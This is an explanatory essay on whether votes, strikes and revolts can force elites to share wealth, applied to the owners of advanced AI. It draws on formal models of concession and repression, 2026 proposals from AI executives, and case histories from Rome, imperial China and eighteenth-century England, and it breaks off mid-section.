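# Can public pressure check concentrated wealth and elite power? The historical evidence and its limits for advanced AI

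## The claim and the sources of public leverage

Public pressure is action by many people outside an elite that makes it risky for the elite to ignore them. It includes votes, strikes, protests, riots and revolts, as well as the credible prospect of them. The elite is the small group that controls the state or owns most of the wealth. In many older societies the same families did both, whereas when a modern government taxes billionaires, one elite is acting against another. Historians, economists and political scientists have long studied how far public pressure limits what an elite can keep for itself. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because a few companies and their shareholders may come to own machines that do much of the work people are now paid to do.

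Many people find reassurance about that prospect in history. The strongest version of their argument is that even kings, who faced no elections and commanded soldiers, watched the price of bread and backed away from taxes that their subjects would not bear. On this view, the owners of AI will have more reason to fear the public, because they have no armies and their fortunes consist largely of shares, which are legal claims that courts uphold, police enforce and a legislature can tax, so either the owners will share the gains or the public will take them.

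Gardels and the economist Emmanuel Saez both hold versions of this view. In *Extreme Inequality Presages The Revolt Against It*, Gardels writes, "When inequality is too vast to last, it doesn't." He adds that the longer and more extreme the concentration of wealth, the more extreme the remedy. In The Straits Times' *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*, Saez points to a precedent: American democracy overcame the great fortunes of the late nineteenth-century Gilded Age by regulating monopolies and taxing progressively.

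Gardels's sentence cannot be refuted because it sets no date by which the inequality must end. The comparison with kings is more useful because it could be shown to be false. It holds only if the owners of AI need the public at least as much as kings did, and kings depended on their peasants for grain, revenue and recruits.

### Five steps, each of which can fail

The reassurance compresses a sequence of events into one. Spelled out, the sequence is this:

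1. People are discontented.
2. They act together.
3. Their action threatens something that the elite needs.
4. The elite concedes rather than represses.
5. The concession lasts.

Inequality alone does not produce discontent. People may put up with a widening gap if their own lives are improving, and several technology executives rely on a similar assumption when they promise abundance instead of redistribution.

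Discontented people may also fail to act together because each person gains from a successful protest whether or not he joins it. Economists call this the collective action problem. Disagreement is a separate obstacle, since people who are equally angry about wealth can vote against each other. In the mid-twentieth century, according to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, poorer and less educated voters in Western democracies mostly backed parties of the left. Now many highly educated people on modest incomes, such as teachers and nurses, vote left, while many better-paid people with fewer qualifications vote right. Big cities and small towns have also diverged politically.

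Even a united public may be unable to threaten anything the elite needs. A strike costs a factory owner little if he already plans to close the factory.

An elite under real threat can concede or repress, and the rich can also leave. The current test is California, where unions have promoted a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* reports that at least 12 billionaires left the state in the first half of 2026, but that it gained 23 others through arrivals and new fortunes. The threat to leave can still frighten a legislature because, as Gardels notes, the richest 1% of Californians account for half the revenue from the income and capital gains taxes on which the state chiefly relies.

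Finally, a concession may not last, because an elite that made a promise under threat can break it once the threat has passed. This is known as the commitment problem.

Every step has to succeed, so overall success is less likely than success at any single step. If, for illustration, each of the five steps had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the chance that all five succeed would be about one in three.

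An optimist has two good replies to this arithmetic. First, people can try again. With three independent attempts at those odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Real attempts are not independent, though, because a crushed revolt leaves its leaders dead or in prison, and a successful strike teaches people how to hold the next one. Second, an elite that looks ahead may concede before anyone has marched, in which case discontent and a believable prospect of joint action would be enough.

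### What an elite needs from the public

A source of leverage is something that an elite needs from the public and that the public can withhold or damage. Five recur in most discussions: work, soldiers and police, taxes, votes, and order.

Work is the most familiar. In August 1980 workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk stopped work, strikes spread across Poland, and the communist government signed an agreement that allowed independent trade unions. It had no other workforce to put in their place. (Sixteen months later it imposed martial law and suspended the unions, so the example also shows how a concession can fail to last.)

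Soldiers and police matter because rulers depend on them to carry out orders. In Petrograd in 1917, troops ordered to fire on crowds mutinied and joined the protesters, and the tsar abdicated within days. Refusing such orders or changing sides is called defection.

Taxes give the public leverage when a government depends on many people paying them. In 1989 and 1990, the British government introduced a flat-rate local charge, which its opponents called the poll tax, and millions of people did not pay it. Collection became slow and expensive, and the government replaced the charge in 1993.

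Voters have leverage over politicians who need their votes to hold office. Zohran Mamdani won the mayoralty of New York City on a promise to tax the rich, and in May 2026 state lawmakers passed his tax on second homes worth more than $5 million, as Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports.

The public can also disrupt order by blocking roads, occupying buildings or rioting. In late 2018 French protesters in yellow vests blocked roundabouts and motorways for weeks over fuel prices, and the government cancelled a planned rise in fuel tax. Unlike a strike, this kind of disruption doesn't require protesters to have work they can withhold, so unemployed people can take part.

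These sources depend on one another. A government that loses an election leaves office because officials, soldiers and police will treat the winner as the lawful government, so the power of a vote depends partly on their obedience. Wage taxes depend on people earning wages, and Gardels observes that in an AI economy more income goes to whoever owns the machines and less to labour. If that shift continued to full automation, a hypothetical state in which machines can do all economically useful work at lower cost than people, strikes would lose their force and wage tax revenue would disappear at the same time.

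### Three outcomes that people confuse

Saying that public pressure "worked" can mean that a ruler fell, a policy changed, or wealth became less concentrated. Any of these can happen without the others.

Mass protests in Egypt brought down President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, after eighteen days. The army took over, and by 2014 a former army chief was president, so the army remained the country's most powerful institution. In France, by contrast, President Emmanuel Macron stayed in office, but the yellow-vest protesters won the decision they wanted on the fuel tax. Macron refused many protesters' demand to restore the general wealth tax his government had abolished, so the richest households kept what they had gained from its abolition.

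The claim about AI concerns the third outcome, or something near it, because the owners must give up enough of their wealth or income for everyone else to live decently. Evidence that protesters can topple presidents or stop a tax supports the claim only indirectly. Wealth shares can also change for reasons unrelated to protest.

### Wealth shares in 2026

The richest 1% of American households held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, by the Federal Reserve's estimates. That is the highest share since the series began in 1989, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). The bottom half held 2.3%. In 1989, the top 1% held 22.8%, according to *As the 1 percent get richer* (Duren), and the bottom half held 3.5%.

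Within the top 1%, the gains have gone disproportionately to the very richest. The top 0.1%, fewer than 137,000 households, held 15% of the national total. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, calculates from the same data that their combined wealth rose from $13.4 trillion at the end of 2019 to nearly $28 trillion. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the richest tenth worldwide own three-quarters of all wealth and the poorer half own 2%. The top 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorer half.

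Whether this concentration is unprecedented depends on which group is measured. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, the economist Krugman (2026) calls the concentration of wealth among the richest 0.0002% of the population far greater than in the Gilded Age. The economist Thomas Piketty, whose methods differ from the Federal Reserve's, estimates that the top 1% held nearly half of American wealth in 1928 and 1929, The Spokesman-Review reports. By that measure, wealth was more concentrated then than it is now, and optimists cite the period because inequality later fell. The causes of that decline are contested.

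These wealth shares are also an imperfect measure of whether public pressure has worked, because they depend heavily on stock and house prices. The top 1% own about half of all equities and mutual funds, so a rising stock market lifts their share, and the housing crash of the late 2000s cut the bottom half's share to under 1%. A collapse in AI stocks would reduce measured inequality even if no one had protested. Wealth shares can also miss what pressure has achieved. Net worth, as Beren defines it, is what a household owns minus what it owes, which leaves out a right to free schooling or medical care. A government could grant the public a great deal in that form without changing the wealth shares.

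### What AI executives offered in 2026

Some of the people best placed to profit from AI already act as though public anger were a serious risk. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, urged billionaires to support a well-designed tax on AI wealth. If they refused, he wrote, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob." In May, Axios reported his warning alongside other proposals. Elon Musk called for a "universal high income", which the federal government would pay out of the growth that robots would bring. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, favoured giving people access to computing power instead of a fixed cash payment. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, wanted the lower-earning half of Americans to pay no federal income tax, and denied that doubling his own taxes would help them.

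OpenAI's more detailed proposals in April, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, included a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and a shift of the tax base toward capital and the gains from AI. The company also floated a four-day working week and taxes related to automated labour. It left open who would pay for the fund. In the passage that Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reproduces, governments and AI companies are to work out together how to provide the initial money. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the list as early and exploratory.

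In July, dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman had proposed placing 5% of OpenAI's equity in a national fund. Investors had valued the company at more than $850 billion, so the stake would have been worth more than $42 billion, or roughly $125 for each person in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a compulsory transfer of 50% from the largest AI companies. The two plans also differ over control, because Sanders's bill, as Fortune (2026) describes it, would give the government voting shares and seats on company boards.

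Optimists can take encouragement that rich men are offering to share before any revolt, as one would expect if the prospect of pressure were enough. But these offers are not yet concessions, meaning transfers, rights or rules that an elite has actually granted, and most would cost the men making them little or be paid for by the government. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* notes that a public shareholding could also shield the company from later regulation. An owner who expects trouble has reason to offer as little as he can to prevent it, and the size of the offer depends on how much trouble he expects. Krugman worries that extreme wealth already brings political influence, so AI arrives when the public is in a poor position to bargain, though he allows that AI itself might provoke the pushback.

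### Kinds of evidence

Scholars have tested parts of the five-step sequence in different ways, and the results do not substitute for one another. A formal model uses equations to describe what rulers and subjects want and can do, and derives what follows. If its assumptions are wrong for a given country, its results are not evidence about that country, even if the derivation is flawless. A case history can show the mechanism at work, including which minister feared which crowd and what he did about it. But historians tend to write about crises, so they give less attention to elites that conceded early and publics that never managed to organise. Statistical studies compare many places or years and estimate an average effect. Unrest and reform may share a cause, such as a bad harvest, so the better studies look for a natural experiment, such as rain on the day of a march, which changes the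 turnout and little else. Even then, an average can hide wide differences between countries. Nearly all the cases and statistics also come from societies whose elites needed large numbers of workers and soldiers. Changing one equation in a model can remove that assumption, but the historical record offers only partial substitutes for societies without that need, such as states that live on oil revenue rather than on taxing their people's work.

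## Models of why rulers make concessions

In the sixteenth century Étienne de La Boétie, a young French lawyer, asked why whole nations obey one man who has no more hands or eyes than any of them. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* he answered that a tyrant has only the power his subjects lend him, and would fall if they stopped serving him. He argued that they keep serving because each layer of the tyrant's supporters can take from the people beneath it. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand under the six hundred.

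In his 1741 essay "Of the First Principles of Government", David Hume argued that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion", because the governed are always stronger than their governors. But he acknowledged that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, though he could lead his own guards only by keeping their good opinion.

On Hume's account, a ruler can rule without most people's consent if he keeps the consent of those with weapons. Neither writer worked out how much a frightened ruler will concede, or whether he will maintain those concessions once he is no longer afraid. Economists later took up both questions by treating revolt as a choice with potential gains and losses.

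### The bargain between rich and poor

The best-known model comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote to avert revolution, even though the new voters would use it to tax them. Other scholars call this the threat-of-revolution hypothesis. Acemoglu and Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel memorial prize in economics with Simon Johnson for studies of how institutions form and affect prosperity (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences*, 2024).

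In the model, a rich elite controls the state and the poor are the majority. At the start of each period, both sides learn how much of the economy a revolt would destroy. In most periods it would destroy everything, so the poor do not attempt it. Occasionally, perhaps in a slump or after a lost war, it would destroy only part of the economy, and the poor could take over the rest. The elite then decides whether to give the poor the vote. If it keeps power, it can still tax income and share out the proceeds. The poor then decide whether to revolt, and any revolt succeeds. The 2000 paper leaves out repression, which Acemoglu and Robinson added in their 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*.

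In a single period, revolt pays if the rich's share of income exceeds the share that revolt would destroy. Suppose income is 100 a year and the rich get 50. Revolt would destroy 30 and leave the poor with 70, where they now have 50, so they gain by revolting. A transfer of 20 would bring them to 70 without a fight and remove the motive. (These numbers, and the calculations built on them below, are an illustration and not the authors' own calibration.)

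The bargain becomes harder when both sides look ahead. After a revolt, the poor would have 70 every year for ever. If people value each year's income at 0.9 of the previous year's, a permanent income starting now is worth ten times its yearly amount. Revolt is then worth 700 to the poor and carrying on as before is worth 500, so the rich have to offer them something worth the difference of 200 to prevent a revolt.

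If the rich pay only in years when revolt is possible, and such years recur with probability q, a transfer of T is worth T now plus 9qT in expected later payments. The rich must therefore set T so that T × (1 + 9q) = 200.

| Chance of a threat in any later year | Transfer needed in each threatened year | Can the rich pay it out of their 50? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 20 | Yes |
| 1 in 2 | 36 | Yes |
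| 1 in 3 | 50 | Just |
| 1 in 5 | 71 | No |
| 1 in 10 | 105 | No |

If the chance is below one third, the poor would do better to revolt even if the rich handed over their entire income in every dangerous year. The rich must then give the poor the vote. Voters can also tax the rich in quiet years, and a tax of 20 every year is worth exactly the 200 required.

A promise of 20 every year would work just as well if the poor could believe it, but they can't, because the elite would stop paying in the first quiet year. This commitment problem also hurts the elite, which has to give up power because the poor don't trust its promises. Paine, a political scientist who works on similar models, writes that rulers prefer temporary concessions, such as higher public-sector wages or subsidies, that leave political institutions unchanged. The opposition rejects these when it expects few chances to threaten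 the ruler again.

Acemoglu and Robinson also considered whether the poor could enforce the elite's promises by remembering whether it had broken earlier ones. This lets the elite keep power even when threats of revolution are somewhat rarer, but if they are rare enough, the elite must still give the poor the vote.

### What the model implies about organised workers

The model implies that a well-organised working class, which can threaten revolt often, will win the vote later than a less organised one. Frequent threats force the elite to keep paying, so the poor can trust that the payments will continue and will settle for them. The elite prefers this to democracy because a voting majority would tax it as heavily as it could without driving capital into untaxed activity.

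Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. Germany fits this explanation imperfectly, because all German men over 25 could vote after 1870. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge this but argue that the vote counted for little, because landlords controlled it in the countryside and parliament could not appoint ministers. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, also used repression. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on why capitalism survives its crises, notes that he banned the socialist party while introducing social insurance to win over its supporters.

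The British evidence is also disputed. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, telling Parliament in 1831 that he wanted reform to prevent revolution, but Osborne argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (2024) that they misinterpret him. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) found that peasants in imperial Russia received less representation where unrest had been more frequent, as the model implies, although later redistribution did not fit the model's commitment mechanism.

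### The correction

Acemoglu and Robinson later revised the theory in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a published comment on the correction, the revision concerns Proposition 1. In that proposition, the elite pays if q is above a single threshold and gives the vote at the first threat if q is below it.

The worked example can show why one line is not enough, though the arithmetic is again illustrative and does not come from the paper. Suppose voters would take 30 a year instead of 20, and threats come one year in five. Payments alone cannot prevent revolt, so under Proposition 1 the elite give the vote at once. But if the poor expect to receive the vote at the next threat anyway, they have less reason to revolt at this one. A payment of just over 7 would then be enough to prevent revolt, and the elite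 would rather pay that and wait.

But the elite would reason the same way at the next threat. If it always postponed the vote, the poor would stop expecting to get it, and payments alone would again be too small. With these numbers, neither always giving the vote nor always paying is a stable policy when q is between one ninth and one third. If both sides respond only to current circumstances, they must choose partly at random. The elite sometimes gives the vote and sometimes only pays, and when it only pays, the poor sometimes revolt, so revolution can happen even though neither side has miscalculated.

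### Repression

The example looks much worse for the poor once the elite can also repress them. Suppose a crackdown always works. Rare threats make payments unconvincing, but they also mean the rich would seldom need a second crackdown. When q is below one third, even a crackdown that used up the rich's whole income for the year would therefore cost them less than giving the poor the vote.

Extending the vote becomes the better choice for the elite if repression is likely enough to fail. If the rich would lose everything in a failed crackdown and threats come one year in ten, they should extend the vote once the chance of failure passes about 26%, even if crackdowns have no other downside. That chance depends largely on whether soldiers and police obey. Hume's point about the guards is therefore important to the model, although its first version did not include them.

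### Whether the vote is a promise that holds

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take the vote back, arguing that once people have the vote and have formed parties, they are hard to exclude again. France is an exception in their own historical survey. It introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but the government took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis-Napoleon seized power in a coup the following year.

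In a review of research on power sharing in autocracies, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that a deal shares power only if it shifts enough power that breaking the deal would hurt the ruler. A formal right alone is not enough. The ruler might, for example, give others control of the agenda on some policy or strengthen an outside body that can enforce the deal. Of the two 2026 plans for a public stake in AI companies, Sanders's comes closer to meeting this test than Altman's because it includes voting shares and board seats.

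A transfer of property may also outlast the threat that produced it. In an extended version of the model, people below a certain income cannot afford to invest, so the gap between them and the rich keeps growing. A large enough transfer, made early, lets the poor begin to build up assets. Inequality then stops growing, and the elite can meet later threats without extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this describes South Korea and Taiwan, where governments alarmed by communism redistributed land. The Korean reform of 1949 redistributed half of all farmland, and the Taiwanese reforms of 1949 to 1953 redistributed about a quarter. Both countries stayed fairly equal, and neither became a democracy until much later. This is encouraging for anyone who cares chiefly about living standards, because the gains lasted without the vote, but they depended on an elite frightened enough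 to give away land.

### Why people with a reason to revolt stay at home

The model treats the poor as one player who revolts when the poor as a group would gain from it. This leaves out the collective action problem, which the economist Mancur Olson had set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a successful revolt would be worth ten years' wages to a worker, and his joining would raise its chance of success by one in 100,000. His expected gain from taking part is about twelve minutes' wages, and he would risk being shot.

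Acemoglu and Robinson address the free-rider problem in one sentence, saying that rebels can exclude people who did not take part when they divide the spoils. That may work for seized land or looted grain, but not for the vote, cheaper bread or a tax on the rich, which benefit people who stayed at home as much as those who marched. Olson's remedy was selective incentives, which are rewards only for people who contribute, such as strike pay for union members, or penalties only for people who don't. He also observed that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large ones. A dozen owners of AI companies would have much less trouble acting together than a hundred million people who each stand to gain a modest sum from taxing them.

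Yet people do join revolts, sometimes in huge numbers and at great risk. Anger, duty and the opinion of neighbours must also motivate them, and Olson's calculation omits these motives. His argument explains why revolt is rare better than it explains why it ever happens. Acemoglu and Robinson's model already includes part of the problem he describes, since they suggest that a low q may reflect a poor population that is unorganised. They leave aside the separate problem of coordination, where nobody joins even though everyone would if they thought the others would. Buchheim and Ulbricht later extended the model to cover it. In their version, a coordination process determines how many people join a revolt, the rebels form the next regime if they win, and the elite can extend the vote to as many or as few people as it likes.

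### Discontent that rulers cannot see

People who fear a government lie about what they think of it. The economist Timur Kuran based a theory of revolution on this in "Sparks and Prairie Fires" (1989) and *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his theory, each person has a private opinion of the regime and a threshold, which is the number of others who must be protesting openly before that person will join them.

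Suppose ten people need 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others, respectively, to be protesting before they join. The first protests alone, because nobody is willing to be the second. If one of the two people who need two others were slightly angrier and needed only one, he would join the first, the two of them would bring in a third, and so on until all ten were protesting. Neither police nor pollsters could have detected that difference the day before.

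*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of how people learn from watching one another, describes several models of this kind. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann applied one to the protests in Leipzig against the East German regime between 1989 and 1991. Ellis and Fender (2011) combined her model with Acemoglu and Robinson's. In their model, each poor person has some private information about how strong the regime is, and people decide publicly, one after another, whether to rebel. A revolution requires everyone to take part, so at first anyone whose information suggests the regime is strong will refuse and block it. But if enough people have already rebelled, such a person ignores that information and joins them.

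This undermines the idea that elites can see a threat growing and concede just enough to contain it. In *Crisis without Collapse*, the elite sets redistribution at the level where revolt stops being worthwhile, so revolution never happens, a tension that its author admits. Real rulers do fall, and if Kuran is right, many fall because they could not see how much they needed to concede.

Ignorance can sometimes help the public, because a nervous ruler may concede to a crowd that would have gone home anyway. But he may also learn from the fall of other rulers to crush the first small protest, since in the example of the ten people the protest grows only if a second person joins.

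### Inequality and capital that can leave

In the 2000 model, greater inequality helps to bring democracy because it makes revolt more attractive and temporary payments less adequate, so the elite has to extend the vote. The political scientist Carles Boix argued instead, in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), that the more unequal a country is, the more a poor majority would take from the rich if it could vote, and the harder the rich will fight to prevent it from voting. On this reasoning, extreme inequality produces repression, and democracy comes more easily to societies that are already fairly equal.

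According to Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book, democracy is most likely at intermediate levels of inequality. In a very equal country the poor have little reason to threaten anyone, and in a very unequal one the elite would rather repress than share. If so, a wide gap between rich and poor won't necessarily correct itself, because beyond some point, widening it strengthens the elite's reasons to resist faster than it weakens their ability to do so.

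The two camps explain British history differently. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates that the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. The coefficient runs from 0, when incomes are equal, to 1, when one person has all the income. They attribute much of the fall to redistribution after the reforms that widened the vote. Basu and Boix (2022) partly reverse this order, concluding that declining inequality, together with the First World War, was crucial in bringing about democracy.

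Boix's other variable was how easily the rich can move their wealth. Landlords cannot take their fields abroad, so they have much to fear from a majority that can tax them. Voters tax mobile capital lightly because they know its owners can move it abroad, so those owners can tolerate democracy.

In the worked example, suppose the rich would leave if voters asked for more than 10 a year. The vote would then cost the rich half as much, so they would have less reason to resist it. But it would also be worth only 100 to the poor, half of what it takes to prevent revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson also conclude, by a different argument, that revolutions are harder to prevent where democracy offers the poor only limited gains. Mobile wealth makes the vote easier to obtain but less useful to people who wanted it in order to tax the rich. Fortunes held in shares are more mobile than landed estates were,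 although a government can still tax a company on the business it does within the country.

### Revolts that need leaders from the elite

Acemoglu and Robinson also treat the rich as one player with identical interests. Peter Turchin, who looks for recurring patterns in the histories of states, thinks that divisions among the rich decide whether popular anger has any effect. In an essay on AI and social stability, he argues that the masses do not make revolutions. Falling living standards produce discontent, but "counter-elites" have to organise it and direct it against the government. These are educated, ambitious people who have broken with the established order or failed to find a place in it. Without them, he writes, American workers have been reduced to voting for populists such as Donald Trump.

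Turchin believes that societies create counter-elites when they produce more candidates for elite positions than there are positions. He blames a surplus of young people with advanced degrees for revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011. He worries most about lawyers, whose number in the United States rose from 1.5 per 1,000 people in 1970 to 4 by 2010. About a quarter of new law graduates' reported starting salaries are around $190,000 and about half are around $60,000, with almost none in between. Many graduates in the lower group owe $160,000 or more. Citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, he predicts that AI will add to their number and cause a severe shock to political stability within about a decade.

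If Turchin is right, AI could give an angry public the organisers it has lacked, while taking away much of the bargaining power of the workers they hoped to organise. But he is more confident than his evidence warrants. He lists Robespierre, Lenin and Castro among the lawyers who led revolutions, but lawyers also fill the parliaments, courts and ministries that revolutionaries try to overthrow, so the list can't show that a surplus of lawyers causes revolt. When a reader pointed out that the United States has no large cohort of angry youth, Turchin agreed that the number of people in the most volatile age group was falling, but replied that the size of this group was not the most important cause of instability.

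A divided elite can also help the public without any revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson list competition within the elite as a rival explanation for the spread of the vote, with one faction enfranchising new groups to gain their support against another. Politicians who wanted to tax AI companies could likewise seek public support against them. Their interest in the public would last only as long as the dispute, and either side might find it easier to settle with the other than to keep its promises to voters.

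## Case histories from Rome to the New Deal

### Rome: striking soldiers and cheap grain

In one of the oldest stories of successful public pressure, the poor walked out rather than threatening to seize the economy as they do in the models. Around 494 BC, many plebeians (Roman citizens outside the hereditary patrician aristocracy) owed money to patricians, who could hold defaulters in bondage. Plebeians also filled the ranks of the army. Livy writes in *Ab urbe condita* that the soldiers first considered killing the consuls, Rome's two chief magistrates, to free themselves from their military oath. They decided that a crime could not dissolve a religious duty, and instead marched to a hill three miles from the city, fortified a camp and waited. People in Rome asked what would happen if a foreign war broke out. The senate sent a negotiator, and the plebeians won the right to elect their own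 officials, the tribunes, who could protect them against the consuls and whom nobody could lawfully harm.

The tribunate lasted for centuries, but the terms Livy reports include nothing about debt. Debt drove the plebeians out of the city again in about 287 BC, in the last of these secessions, and they won the power to make binding decisions in their own assembly. By then the richest plebeian families held high office and had formed a joint nobility with the patricians, and they took little interest in poor debtors. Some historians doubt much of the story because Livy wrote more than 450 years after the first secession and no contemporary account survives. The patricians' dependence on the plebeians is easier to believe, since early Rome relied on its citizens to fight.

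Later gains came through the assemblies. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus passed a law to give poor citizens plots of public land, much of which rich men had occupied. A group of senators and their followers beat him to death that year, but his land commission continued its work. According to the historian Appian, a later law let the new smallholders sell their plots, and the rich began buying them out.

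Ten years after Tiberius's law, his brother Gaius arranged for the state to sell grain to citizens in Rome every month at a fixed price. Garnsey and Rathbone (1985), in *The Background to the Grain Law of Gaius Gracchus*, trace the law to repeated shortages, which wars had made worse because armies competed with the city for grain. In 138 BC a consul, Scipio Nasica, had faced a crowd angry about food prices and persuaded it that he was the best judge of what to do. Five years later he led the men who killed Tiberius. ACOUP's *Collections* (2025), a series of essays on ancient history, deliberately makes the case against both brothers to correct the habit of presenting them as early progressives. Garnsey and Rathbone accept that Gaius wanted to weaken the senate but think he also meant to solve a real supply problem.

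Gaius died in 121 BC, when the senate had a consul use force against him and his supporters, but the sale of cheap grain continued. The dictator Sulla apparently ended the sales around 81 BC, but they resumed within a decade, and from 58 BC the grain was free. Augustus, the first emperor, wanted to abolish the distributions because he thought they led people to neglect farming. Suetonius, in *The Life of Augustus*, quotes him as saying that he kept them because he felt sure someone would revive them "through desire for popular favour". Competition among ambitious men thus protected the grain in a way that a promise could not, because anyone who took it away would give his rivals a popular cause.

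Rome's grain dole survived, in changing forms, almost as long as the western empire. Much of the grain came as tax or rent from Sicily, Sardinia and later Africa and Egypt, so provincial farmers, not the rich of Rome, bore most of the cost of keeping the capital quiet. The citizens who received the dole kept it even as they lost most of their political power. Soon after Augustus died, the senate replaced the assemblies in choosing magistrates.

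Historians of Rome disagree about how much the crowd influenced policy in the late Republic. Millar, in *The Crowd in Rome in the Late Republic*, points out that the senate could debate but not legislate, so an officeholder who wanted a law had to go out to the Forum and propose it to the people. He calls this a direct democracy. Hölkeskamp (2000), in *The Roman Republic*, objects that Millar's definition is too formal because it leaves out the social hierarchy within which Romans voted.

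According to *Plebs and Politics in Late Republican Rome* (2001), a review of his book, Henrik Mouritsen estimates that Rome's old assembly ground had room for at most 3,800 participants and the Forum for about 10,000. The city had perhaps 250,000 inhabitants in the time of the Gracchi. Voters received no pay for a lost day's work, so Mouritsen concludes that the typical crowd consisted of people with money and time. He also doubts that a working democracy would have waited until 58 BC to give its hungry citizens free grain.

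In *The People's Voice and the Speakers' Platform*, Yakobson finds Mouritsen's argument about numbers powerful but is not convinced by his conclusion. Mouritsen accepts that after 133 BC, laws attacking the senate's vital interests passed almost as regularly as laws it approved, and that the senate resorted to vetoes, religious obstruction and violence. Yakobson doubts that an obedient assembly could have changed so suddenly, since aristocrats had always competed for popular support. Robert Morstein-Marx, whom Yakobson also reviews, thinks the crowds were made up of ordinary people and were well informed, but that public speeches led them to support a system that kept the elite in charge.

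All of them agree that the crowd could not propose a law itself. It needed an officeholder willing to do it, so it had the most influence when members of the elite were competing with one another.

### Imperial China: the Mandate of Heaven and the granaries

Chinese emperors claimed to rule by the Mandate of Heaven, the doctrine that Heaven gives the right to rule to a virtuous house and withdraws it from a bad one. The Zhou kings had used it to justify overthrowing the Shang dynasty in the eleventh century BC. Floods, famine and revolt counted as signs of Heaven's displeasure, so an emperor who faced them might cut taxes, distribute grain or issue an edict blaming himself. But the doctrine provided no way to remove a ruler except by defeating him, and any rebel who won could say that Heaven had chosen him.

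Wang Mang, a regent of the Han dynasty, took the throne in AD 9, claiming that the mandate of Heaven had passed to him. He then attempted the most radical redistribution in any of these cases, banning the sale of land and ordering families with large holdings to give up the excess. Landowners resisted, and he dropped the policy within three years. The Yellow River flooded and changed course, famine followed, and in AD 18 starving peasants in the east rose under Fan Chong. They painted their eyebrows red to recognise one another in battle and became known as the Red Eyebrows. They defeated government armies, and in AD 23 other rebels killed Wang Mang. Two years later the Red Eyebrows captured the capital and put a boy on the throne, but they could not govern or feed themselves there. In AD 27 they surrendered to Liu Xiu, a landowner from the old imperial family who had restored the Han dynasty.

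As emperor, Liu Xiu cut the land tax from a tenth of the harvest to a thirtieth and freed many slaves. The tax cut helped peasants who owned their fields, but tenants still owed rent to their landlords. When he ordered a survey of landholdings in AD 39, powerful families concealed what they owned and some rebelled. Large landowners remained strong under his dynasty, even though peasants had helped to destroy the one before it.

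Peng Zhou writes in Asia Times that he and two colleagues tried to track inequality in China across two thousand years by comparing the recorded pay of officials and peasants, converted into rice. Under the Han, officials came to earn 30 times as much as peasants. The gap narrowed during wars and rebellions, when desperate courts cut officials' pay, but Zhou says everyone was worse off in the chaos. The ratio covers pay but not land, so it cannot show whether revolts redistributed property.

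In China, state granaries helped people without a revolt. From the first century BC, officials bought grain when it was cheap and sold it when it was expensive. Pierre-Étienne Will and R. Bin Wong's *Nourish the People* (1991) describes how the Qing dynasty expanded this into an empire-wide system in the eighteenth century. Fear of revolt was one motive, so an optimist could fairly call the system a concession by an elite that looked ahead. But officials also believed they had a duty to feed people, and the state got most of its revenue from a land tax that starving peasants could not pay. The system decayed in the nineteenth century as wars drained the treasury, and a famine in north China between 1876 and 1879 killed roughly ten million people.

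### Bread riots and peasant wars in England and Germany

In eighteenth-century England, hungry crowds often got what they wanted within a day. In Bentley's summary, E. P. Thompson's "The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century" (1971) describes the rioters as disciplined, with clear aims. They usually made farmers, millers and bakers sell at a "just price" that poor families could afford, rather than taking bread for nothing. Thompson argued that they were defending an old belief that dealers should not profit from hunger. Many magistrates shared this belief, so they often pressed dealers to lower prices before calling for troops.

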